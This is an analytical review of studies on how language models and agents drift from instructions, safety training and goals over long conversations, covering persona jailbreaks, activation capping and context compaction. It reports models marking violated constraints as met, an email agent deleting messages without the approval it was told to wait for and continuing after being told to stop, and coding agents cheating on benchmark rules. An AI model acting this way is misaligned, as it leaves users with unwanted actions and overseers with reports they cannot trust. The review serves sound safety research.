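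Human raters were stricter than the automated checks. Of 486 constraints checked individually by both people and a judge model, people marked 61 as not met, including 27 clear violations, while the judge marked 26 as not met and found no clear violations. In whole proposals, the raters saw a clear violation in 2 of 26 written in a single turn and in 15 of 41 written under pressure. The judges may have been more lenient because, unlike the raters, they saw the checklist in which each model marked its own proposal as meeting the constraints. The raters also disagreed a good deal. Across two sets of 55 proposals, individual raters marked from 15 to 86 violations per set.

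Kruthof describes a run that failed in a different way. The brief, for a study of measles, excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Flash-Lite set the cutoff at 1,000 in its first proposal and every later one, marking the constraint as satisfied each time. When asked separately to list the constraints, it gave 1,000 after the second and fourth turns, then correctly gave 10,000 after the fifth. The model seems to have copied its own first mistake, like the models in Laban and Hayashi's study that relied on their early answers. The user's later requests didn't cause the error.

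### Are the later requests new instructions?

A user who asks for one more component may be willing to relax the original brief. The brief and the later requests both came from the user, so they have equal rank in the instruction hierarchy. Some of the drift from the brief may therefore be the model following the user's later requests.

But the system prompt had already settled this question by telling the model to refuse changes that break a constraint. Most of the requests also didn't conflict directly with any constraint. A model can add a component to a study and stay within the budget, for example, and GPT-5.4's low rate with Opus as judge suggests that it's often possible to satisfy both the request and the constraints.

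Conflicts may increase as the additions accumulate. Proposals written under pressure averaged 14.6 methodological elements, compared with 9.7 for those written in one turn, and each element requires money or time. Under pressure, models violated 26% of resource limits but only 4% of outright prohibitions. The 26% figure comes from just seven constraints, and Kruthof found no clear evidence that pressure affected some types of constraint more than others.

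The content of the requests mattered more than the number of turns. Adherence was about a third of a point higher on the four-point scale when the user wrote "Continue." instead of requesting changes.

Kruthof also added checkpoints after the second and fourth turns, where the model had to review the brief. If models drifted because they had lost track of the constraints, this should have stopped it. The share of non-compliant runs fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama and from 76% to 72% for Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25%. With GPT-5.4 as judge, Sonnet's rate fell from 99% to 87% overall, and from 100% to 55% among final proposals that hadn't hit an output limit. Losing track of the constraints therefore seems to be part of the problem for some models and not for others.

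Kruthof examined 282 cases from five of the models in which a proposal departed from a constraint. The models asked to renegotiate the constraint in only two of these cases. They usually listed it in their own checklists and marked it as met, and they never flagged a departure. Kruthof calls this pattern "knows but violates", though the models showed no sign of knowing that they had broken the constraints they listed.

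Kruthof argues that simple forgetting can't explain the drift, since the longest conversation filled only 6% of a model's context window. Attention dilution remains possible, because it depends on the number of tokens rather than how full the window is. Conversations ended at an average of about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, depending on the model, and Du and colleagues found losses from neutral filler at similar lengths. However, dilution would explain a gradual decline better than Flash-Lite's jump at the second turn.

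### Goal neglect in people

People can also state a rule and fail to follow it. Duncan describes two examples from patients with frontal lobe damage in *The central executive component of working memory*. The neurologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. Some said "I must raise my hand!" when they saw the light, but didn't raise it. Another patient was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. The patient started cutting, agreed that this was against the instruction, and kept cutting.

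*Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) showed that some healthy people do something similar, which the paper called goal neglect. These people feel as though the requirement has slipped their mind.

*Inattention and task switching performance* describes a letter-monitoring task in which a screen first tells the person to watch the left or the right side. Thirteen pairs of letters or digits then appear, a new pair every 0.4 seconds. The person reads aloud the letters on the chosen side and ignores the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus sign means to watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign means to watch the left. Someone who neglects this rule can keep reading from the wrong side and still explain correctly what the signs mean.

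Duncan and colleagues found that neglect occurs when a task is new, people get little feedback on their errors, and they have to handle several requirements at once. Under these conditions, neglect was closely linked to general intelligence scores and extremely common after frontal damage. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* summarises a later account, in which people turn the instructions into a mental model of the task. This model has limited capacity, so when the instructions are complicated, some parts drop out or carry too little weight, even though people can still report those parts.

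DriftBench's conditions were similar, since its models had many requirements and no feedback on whether they had met them. If a limited task model explained their failures, briefs with more constraints should have caused more failures. Kruthof found no such effect, but the briefs had only five to eight constraints, too narrow a range to rule out an effect.

The comparison also has limits. In the letter task, no request conflicts with the rule, and it is clear whether the person switched sides. In DriftBench, the user keeps asking for more, and deciding whether a stretched constraint has been broken takes judgement. A closer equivalent would add Kruthof's restatement test to SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations, where the questions don't conflict with the constraint. If models could still state "Don't use any pronouns" at the turn where they used one, and the request hadn't changed, competing instructions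 would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level, which would make it less of a problem than drift that keeps growing. They tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in short conversations. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. They measured drift as the distance between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model.

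This distance went up and down over the conversation but didn't keep growing. To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

If b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink on the next turn, and D* is the distance at which the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4. They interpret the negative slope b as a force that pulls the model back.

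A negative slope can also arise without such a force. If the distance varied purely by chance around a fixed average, an unusually high value would on average be followed by an ordinary one, and b would be −1. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05, which is consistent with random variation from turn to turn and no drift for a force to correct.

The equation also implies that each turn multiplies any deviation from D* by 1 + b. When the user repeated the original goal during the conversation, Llama 3.1 8B's slope b was −2.44, so deviations would grow by 44% a turn, alternating between the two sides of D* and never settling. The task had only eight turns, so the estimates are most likely too noisy to describe the dynamics.

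Distance from GPT-4.1 is also an indirect measure of drift, because a model can choose different words and still follow every constraint. Measures of compliance give mixed evidence that drift levels off. In DriftBench, Flash-Lite lost most of its adherence at the second turn and little afterward, as Dongre and colleagues would predict, but its proposals kept growing more complex. In SEQUOR, accuracy declined over 50 turns, far longer than the conversations in which Dongre and colleagues saw a stable level. Drift can also level off when compliance is already poor. Flash-Lite was non-compliant in about four-fifths or more of its runs from the second turn to the fifth.

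## Persona and safety behaviour in long conversations

Over a long conversation, a model can become less likely to follow a user's instructions, such as a word limit. Behaviour it learned in training can also weaken, such as acting as a helpful assistant and directing people in crisis to sources of help.

### OpenAI's statement and what followed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement came just after the New York Times reported on a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide in April after extensive interactions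 with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*).

The statement gave no figures for the decline. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, which it had chosen because failure was likely.

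A long conversation history can make a model safer as well as less safe. OpenAI trained a model to use earlier signs of distress when interpreting a later request. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

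### The same history can help or harm

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model a log ending at one of the user's messages and scored the model's reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with up to 20 messages of history, and 41.1% of the time with 350 more messages.

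To test whether earlier bad replies caused such changes, Moore and colleagues held constant the share of the assistant's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still lowered the rate at which the assistant discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points. They conclude that length has an effect beyond that of the earlier replies. But at a constant share, a longer history contains more examples. A 20% share is 2 replies out of 10 but 40 out of 200. Evidence accumulation could therefore explain this result too.

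Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same history. In a 116-turn chat with GPT-5, a researcher had played Lee, a user who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The other models received this chat as if they had written the assistant's replies, followed by one of 12 test messages, such as a proposal to stop taking psychiatric medication. Each model also answered these messages after only 50 turns of the chat and, separately, with no history.

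Human raters scored how risky the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even without history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely as the history grew. They often used the relationship with the user to support an intervention and took responsibility for the earlier replies.

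The raters didn't know which model had written each answer, but they knew how much history the model had received, which could have influenced their scores. The study also used one invented user and usually one answer per test. Still, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a similar split. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B intervened more often when a distressed user's messages also had a delusional framing, while three other open models intervened less often.

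### Finding the Assistant Axis

A persona is the character a model presents, normally a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default persona in the internal activity of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They used another model to filter out replies that didn't fit the role, then averaged the original model's activity over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

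In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' ordinary replies were close to the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity during ordinary replies minus the average activity across the roles.

They then changed the models' activity along this axis and found that this affected behaviour. When they pushed Qwen away from the Assistant end and told it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing the models towards the Assistant end made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona.

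### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the user. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Distance from the Assistant persona makes harmful behaviour more likely, but which persona the model adopts also matters. In another test, a model first played a role and then received a harmful question. Its position on the axis during the first reply correlated moderately (0.39–0.52) with the rate of harmful answers to that question. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

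The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position during its reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most on the latest message, rather than on its previous position.

The analysis doesn't fully support this conclusion. A message about grief probably comes from a therapy-like conversation, so it could predict the model's position even if the earlier messages had caused the drift. A better test would also use the model's previous position as a predictor.

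One of their case studies is more direct evidence that drift can reverse. A jailbreak made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, and its position moved far from the Assistant end. Its position returned to the normal range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the runs, although the jailbreak was still in the context window.

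### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, which prevents a model's activity from moving too far from the Assistant end. If h is the activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis with length 1, and τ is the limit, capping replaces h with

$$h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If τ is 5 and the activity's position on the axis is 2, the cap adds 3 and moves it to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average for ordinary Assistant replies and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

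Across 1,100 persona jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Before capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a reduction of this size would still leave at least a quarter of them succeeding. Performance didn't fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. These tests didn't measure creative writing or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its default persona.

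Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using the same kinds of tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. The jailbreaks also came in a system prompt rather than through gradual drift. For long conversations, the evidence is a few replayed case studies. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it gave more measured answers and encouraged healthier behaviour. This shows that movement along the axis contributes to such failures, but it doesn't explain why the conversation caused the movement.

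### Conversations between models

When two models talk to each other, no person brings the conversation back to an ordinary task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied whether such conversations settle into recurring patterns, which they call attractors. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models.

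Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a vector representing its content and style. Conversations between copies began in similar places, then moved towards regions that differed by model. To measure the separation between these regions, they divided the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. For models A and B with spreads $W_A$ and $W_B$ and a distance $D$ between their centres, this score equals

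$$S = \frac{D^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A}$$

The eight models' scores are weak evidence of separate regions. All eight were above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence of separation, but the formula gives more than 1 for any two sets of replies that vary at all, and 2 for two identical sets. Seven of the eight scores were below 2.4. Repeated runs are better evidence because they ended in similar regions, and conversations without assigned sides did too. Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did.

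When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku about a quarter.

Ko and Geiping cite a figure from Anthropic for one well-known attractor, the "spiritual bliss" state, in which models exchange mystical or symbolic messages. More than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to this state. Ko and Geiping don't themselves count how many conversations reached an attractor.

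The pattern varies between generations of models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and 35% of Opus 4's. The newer Claude Mythos Preview's most common topic was uncertainty, at 50%, and 55% of its conversations ended in loops about the conversation itself (*Section 7* of the same summary).

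Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a slight bias accumulates when a model keeps answering itself. If each reply keeps a share k of the previous message's spiritual content and adds a fixed amount b, the content settles at b/(1 − k), which is ten times b when k is 0.9. If two models with different biases talk to each other, the gap between their levels of spiritual content shrinks to (1 − k)/(1 + k) of what it is when each talks to itself.

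Ko and Geiping's average of 23.6% would imply that k is about 0.13, which would amplify a bias by just 15%. In this simplified model, copying is therefore too weak to produce a strong attractor in the debates. The opposing roles may have limited copying, and k could be much higher in open-ended conversations.

A model can leave its usual persona without becoming less safe. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested six models after they had held 60-message conversations with themselves. Safe responses became more common, and the spiritual bliss state led to the most aligned responses overall.

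### Can trained behaviour suffer interference?

Training could be treated as the first list in an AB-AC experiment and the conversation as the second. The cue is a user in distress. Training pairs this cue with offering help, and the conversation pairs it with the way the assistant has been responding so far. A failure to offer help would then be retroactive interference.

A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so interference could affect which response the model selects but couldn't erase the trained one. This account fits GPT-4o's decline in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, but not the improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because more competing replies shouldn't strengthen the trained response.

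Evidence accumulation can explain both results. Lee's chat contains many examples of an assistant accepting delusions and many signs that the user is unwell. A model that treats the chat mainly as a guide to its own behaviour should become riskier, while one that treats it mainly as information about the user should become safer. Because this explanation fits opposite results, it is hard to refute unless researchers can separately measure what each model infers.

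A simpler possibility is that the model adapts to the user's tone and beliefs, whatever the assistant said earlier. Qwen's recovery after ordinary questions fits this. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found evidence against it when they tested three open models, each against a copy of itself playing a persistent hostile user. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% by the end of 101 messages, and it kept falling even as the user's messages became milder. They suggest that the model's earlier concessions made further ones more likely, though a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim.

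To separate these explanations, experiments must change the user's messages and the assistant's replies independently. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared models' performance with and without their own past replies in the context, but did not test safety. It found that these replies interfered in about 14% of turns in a sample of ordinary conversations. In the tests below, each conversation would end with the same message from a user in distress, after a history that had made the model less safe.

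| Change to the history | Interference predicts | Evidence accumulation predicts | Adaptation to the user predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the assistant's unsafe replies with safe ones | Safer answer | Safer answer | Little change |
| State that a faulty model wrote those replies | Little change | Safer answer | Little change |
| Rewrite the user's earlier messages in a neutral tone | Little change | Smaller change | Safer answer |

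Attention dilution is also a possible explanation. The training isn't in the context window, but the user's warning signs are, and they get a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. Replacing the history with unrelated text of the same length would test this. If dilution is responsible, the answer should remain unsafe, whereas under the other three explanations it should be safer.

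## Agents that keep pursuing an old goal

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by buying shares or deleting emails. It may work for hours without a person reading its replies, so the record of its own actions can fill most of its context window. If those actions served a goal that no longer applies, the record may lead the agent to keep pursuing that goal instead of the current one.

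### A simulated hedge fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulation in which a model manages a hedge fund's portfolio. The system prompt sets the goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is one quarter of a year. The model gets a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it uses tools to look up emissions and to buy and sell stocks. Polluting companies grow much faster than clean ones, so no purchase serves both goals.

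In some runs, messages push the agent towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read about a rival that did better after dropping its environmental rules, or get an email from a pension fund that needs higher returns. The messages never tell the agent to change its goal. If it starts to shift towards the other goal, it also sees news stories that praise the fund's new direction.

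The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If in the baseline run the agent puts 80% of its available budget into stocks that suit its goal, but under pressure it puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. A separate score for inaction measures how much of the portfolio the agent should have sold but kept.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding an instruction to pursue only that goal and ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case.

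In a harder version, the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund managed $5 billion, then sell its polluting stocks and minimise emissions. It had to check the fund's size itself to know when to switch. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the longest runs went beyond 100,000 tokens. The target is the emissions goal in the system prompt. The profit-seeking trades come after it, so they interfere retroactively.

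Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for wrong purchases stayed at zero in all 240 of these runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Agents were generally more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

### Distance or repeated actions

Drift grew with the length of the first phase. A longer phase puts more text between the system prompt and the current decision, but it also adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing the history.

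To test whether distance alone caused the drift, they replaced the first phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure and rose only slightly with length, so distance alone explains little of the effect. Varied but irrelevant text would be a harder test than a repeated token, though, since Du and colleagues found that essays generally did more harm than spaces.

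To test how strongly an agent's past actions influence it, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern couldn't make any trades, which counted as drift. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This shows that agents imitate their past replies, but not that they adopt a goal in the same way, because the random strings contained no goal.

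The models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to be most affected by the nonsense replies. Within each model, Arike and colleagues compared the two experiments at only five lengths. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only one of their six correlations does. Scores in both experiments tend to rise with length, so they could correlate even if the causes were different. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

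Another check deleted the conversation once the first phase ended but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer grew with the length of the first phase. This is good evidence that the history matters, and that agents weren't simply overwhelmed by a large portfolio. The check can't show whether the history's length or the past actions in it matter, because it removes both.

Past actions can also help an agent keep to its goal. An agent under pressure usually starts by following its system prompt, and each quarter adds another example of doing so. When the goal changes, all the earlier examples favour the wrong behaviour. Evidence accumulation predicts both effects, as well as the results Arike and colleagues got when they swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase, and Sonnet bought some wrong stocks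 when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, and Sonnet still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini with either history.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. Their score describes the portfolio at one point in time:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t}$$

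S is the amount invested in stocks that suit the system prompt's goal, M is the amount invested in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. It can return its score to zero by selling the wrong ones.

In their own runs, the newer models resisted pressure almost perfectly for 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, which Menon and colleagues included for comparison, drifted.

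They then gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit towards low emissions. Each model continued the run for 10 quarters under a system prompt that still set profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued to drift. In one run, Qwen wrote that a renewable energy holding reinforced the fund's commitment to sustainability. Reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal.

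In another test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters minimising emissions as instructed, then 10 more with profit as the goal. When newer models took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within 10 quarters. It was also the only model that resisted inherited drift in every version of the stock-trading test.

The record inherited from the pressure run contains GPT-4o mini's trades and, because that model had drifted, could also include messages praising the change. A model that continued to drift may have been responding to this praise. Replacing the praise with neutral news would show how much the trades matter on their own. All the takeovers in the pressure test started from this one run, so a different record might have given different results.

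### Naming the right goal

Many of the models that scored badly still named the right goal. After taking over from the 32-quarter phase, they put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. In a run of its own, Qwen called two slow-growing stocks prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, even though the system prompt had told it to include earlier investments in its budget. This resembles goal neglect, though Qwen did follow its goal when making new purchases.

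The score can make this failure look like almost complete drift. If the budget is the same every quarter and prices don't change, an agent that inherits 42 quarters of low-emission stocks and then makes perfect purchases for 10 quarters still has 42/52 of its money in the wrong stocks, a score of 0.81. If the first phase lasted 16 quarters instead of 32, the score would be 26/36, or 0.72.

Menon and colleagues found higher scores after the longer phase and suggest that context length may increase drift. But the calculation gives the longer phase a higher score even though the agent behaves identically in both cases. Scoring new purchases and old holdings separately, as Arike and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

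Unclear instructions explain some of the failures. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently only when the system prompt said that the budget included earlier investments. This clarification made little difference for most other models.

### Reversing the goal

The goal reversal test used the same model throughout. The agent maximised profit for 15 quarters. Menon and colleagues then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, and the agent continued for 10 more quarters.

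This has the form of an AB-AC experiment. The cue (A) is the quarterly report with its list of stocks. The agent first responds by buying for growth (B), then has to buy for low emissions (C) when given the same kind of report. An agent that keeps buying for growth makes an intrusion error.

Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched, and Sonnet switched in most runs when it reasoned first. Agents nearly always followed one goal completely, so Menon and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent switched.

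The agent has no record that anything changed, unlike a person who learns two lists. The edit replaced the old goal with the new one at the start of the input, so the agent sees an instruction to minimise emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which it apparently did the opposite. In one run, Sonnet's reasoning version wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell everything.

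The edit also makes the direction of interference ambiguous. The target is the new goal, which was set after the trades, so the interference is proactive. But in the text the model reads, the trades come after the goal, as in retroactive interference. Announcing the new goal in a message after the trades would make the two orders agree. It might also help the agent switch, since Laddha and colleagues found that models often follow the later of two messages.

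An AB-AC experiment also needs a control, which here would be an agent that has the emissions goal from the start. The earlier pressure runs can't be the control because the agents in them had a profit goal. In addition, the messages in the last 10 quarters pushed the agent towards profit, so an agent that failed to switch may have been giving in to them instead of repeating its old behaviour.

### Reasoning and obedience to the system prompt

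Reasoning helped different models in different tests. It allowed Sonnet to switch goals in the reversal test, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched with or without it. After the takeover that followed a 16-quarter first phase, reasoning helped Gemini but not Sonnet.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether obedience to the system prompt predicts resistance to drift. They put an instruction to pursue profit in the system prompt and a conflicting instruction to keep emissions low in the user message directly after it, with no history of trades.

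| Model | After taking over the pressure run | Goal reversal | Direct conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept to the system prompt's goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Kept the old goal | Next best at following the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted | Switched | Usually followed the user |

Qwen was fairly obedient in a direct conflict but drifted easily. Gemini usually followed the user over the system prompt, yet it followed a new system prompt despite 15 quarters of its own contrary behaviour. Outside the GPT models, then, obedience in a direct conflict is a poor predictor of resistance to drift. One reason may be that a direct conflict requires the model to rank two instructions, whereas an inherited history contains no competing instruction.

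### The emergency room

Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients' deaths, complaints and warnings all pressured the agent to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient came first. For example, if two insured and two uninsured patients alternate in the queue, starting with an insured one, one of the four pairs is in the wrong order and the score is 0.25.

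Most newer models resisted the pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Sonnet with reasoning did not. Models recovered from inherited drift much better than in the stock simulation. After the pressure run, only Qwen had notable drift left, and after a switch of goals, only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully.

Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Past mistakes are also easier to undo in the queue, because patients leave it and the agent can reorder the rest. Unsold stocks remain in the portfolio. The scores are harder to interpret than in the stock simulation, since a model that puts a dying uninsured patient first may be acting on values from its training rather than on pressure in the context.

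All these results come from few runs, usually 10 per stock-trading test and 5 per emergency-room test. An agent that drifts in a quarter of its runs has a 6% chance of not drifting in any of 10 runs, and a 24% chance of not drifting in any of 5.

### When a summary drops the instruction

In all these simulations, the current goal stayed in the context window. When a long run outgrows the window, a summary often replaces the older text, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model can no longer attend to it.

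In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval before acting. The agent began deleting emails without approval. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the whole inbox was deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

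The cause is uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but thought she might have missed one. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it several times to stop. The agent may not have read those messages while its commands were running.

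Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 100 sessions. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so losing the instruction does not fully explain the deletions. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. A summary can therefore add a competing instruction as well as remove the right one.

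Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, more directly separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of a long context, using rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in a context of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. Since 5,900 tokens is short by current standards, the test doesn't rule out that length causes problems in much longer contexts.

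The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model. Across seven models, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules from zero to 50%, but it raised violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing personal data, by only 6 percentage points. Models also learn to follow general safety rules in training, and compaction doesn't remove what they learned there.

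### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other compaction methods kept only 17% of the instructions they had inserted into long contexts. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. Instructions survived more often when they were near the end of the text or in shorter contexts. When a small model collected the user's instructions in a separate list and software added that list to the summary, over 90% of the instructions survived.

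Newer models also lose instructions on realistic tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, although the summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints.

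Salle and colleagues attribute the increase to each summary building on the last, so a lost rule never returns. Differences between models may also contribute. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the models that lose the most rules also write the most summaries, the later averages will mostly reflect those models.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build from the files it has already written, but a ban on changing a particular file may exist only in the conversation. This could also explain why task performance usually changed little with more frequent compaction, even as the rules disappeared.

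A rule's absence from an agent's summary doesn't prove that losing the rule caused a violation. In the program-rebuilding runs where agents cheated, they began before the first summary, while the rules were still in the context window. Salle and colleagues suggest that the violation may instead cause the omission, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary.

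## Remedies from human memory research, tried on models

A summary shortens an agent's history, but it may drop the instruction that matters. Psychologists have studied more selective ways to reduce interference, such as telling people to forget a list or testing them on it before they learn the next one. Researchers have tried versions of several of these methods on language models. Most of the human experiments concern proactive interference, in which older material makes it harder to recall the newest.

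### Instructions to forget

Bäuml and Kliegl (2013), in *The critical role of retrieval processes in release from proactive interference*, had 24 students learn three lists of 12 unrelated words and then recall the third. Students recalled 41.3% of the third list when they expected a test on all three. They recalled 67.7% when the experimenters told them to forget the first two lists before showing them the third, a procedure psychologists call directed forgetting. They did about as well when they had learned no earlier lists (68.4%).

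The instruction to forget also made recall faster. People recalled the remaining words an average of 8.1 seconds after the first word with the instruction and 10.9 seconds after it without the instruction. People take longer when they have more items to search through, so Bäuml and Kliegl conclude that the instruction let people leave most of the old words out of their search. Old words made up only about 5% of responses in either case. Interference mainly stopped people from finding new words, whereas models under interference often give an old entry.

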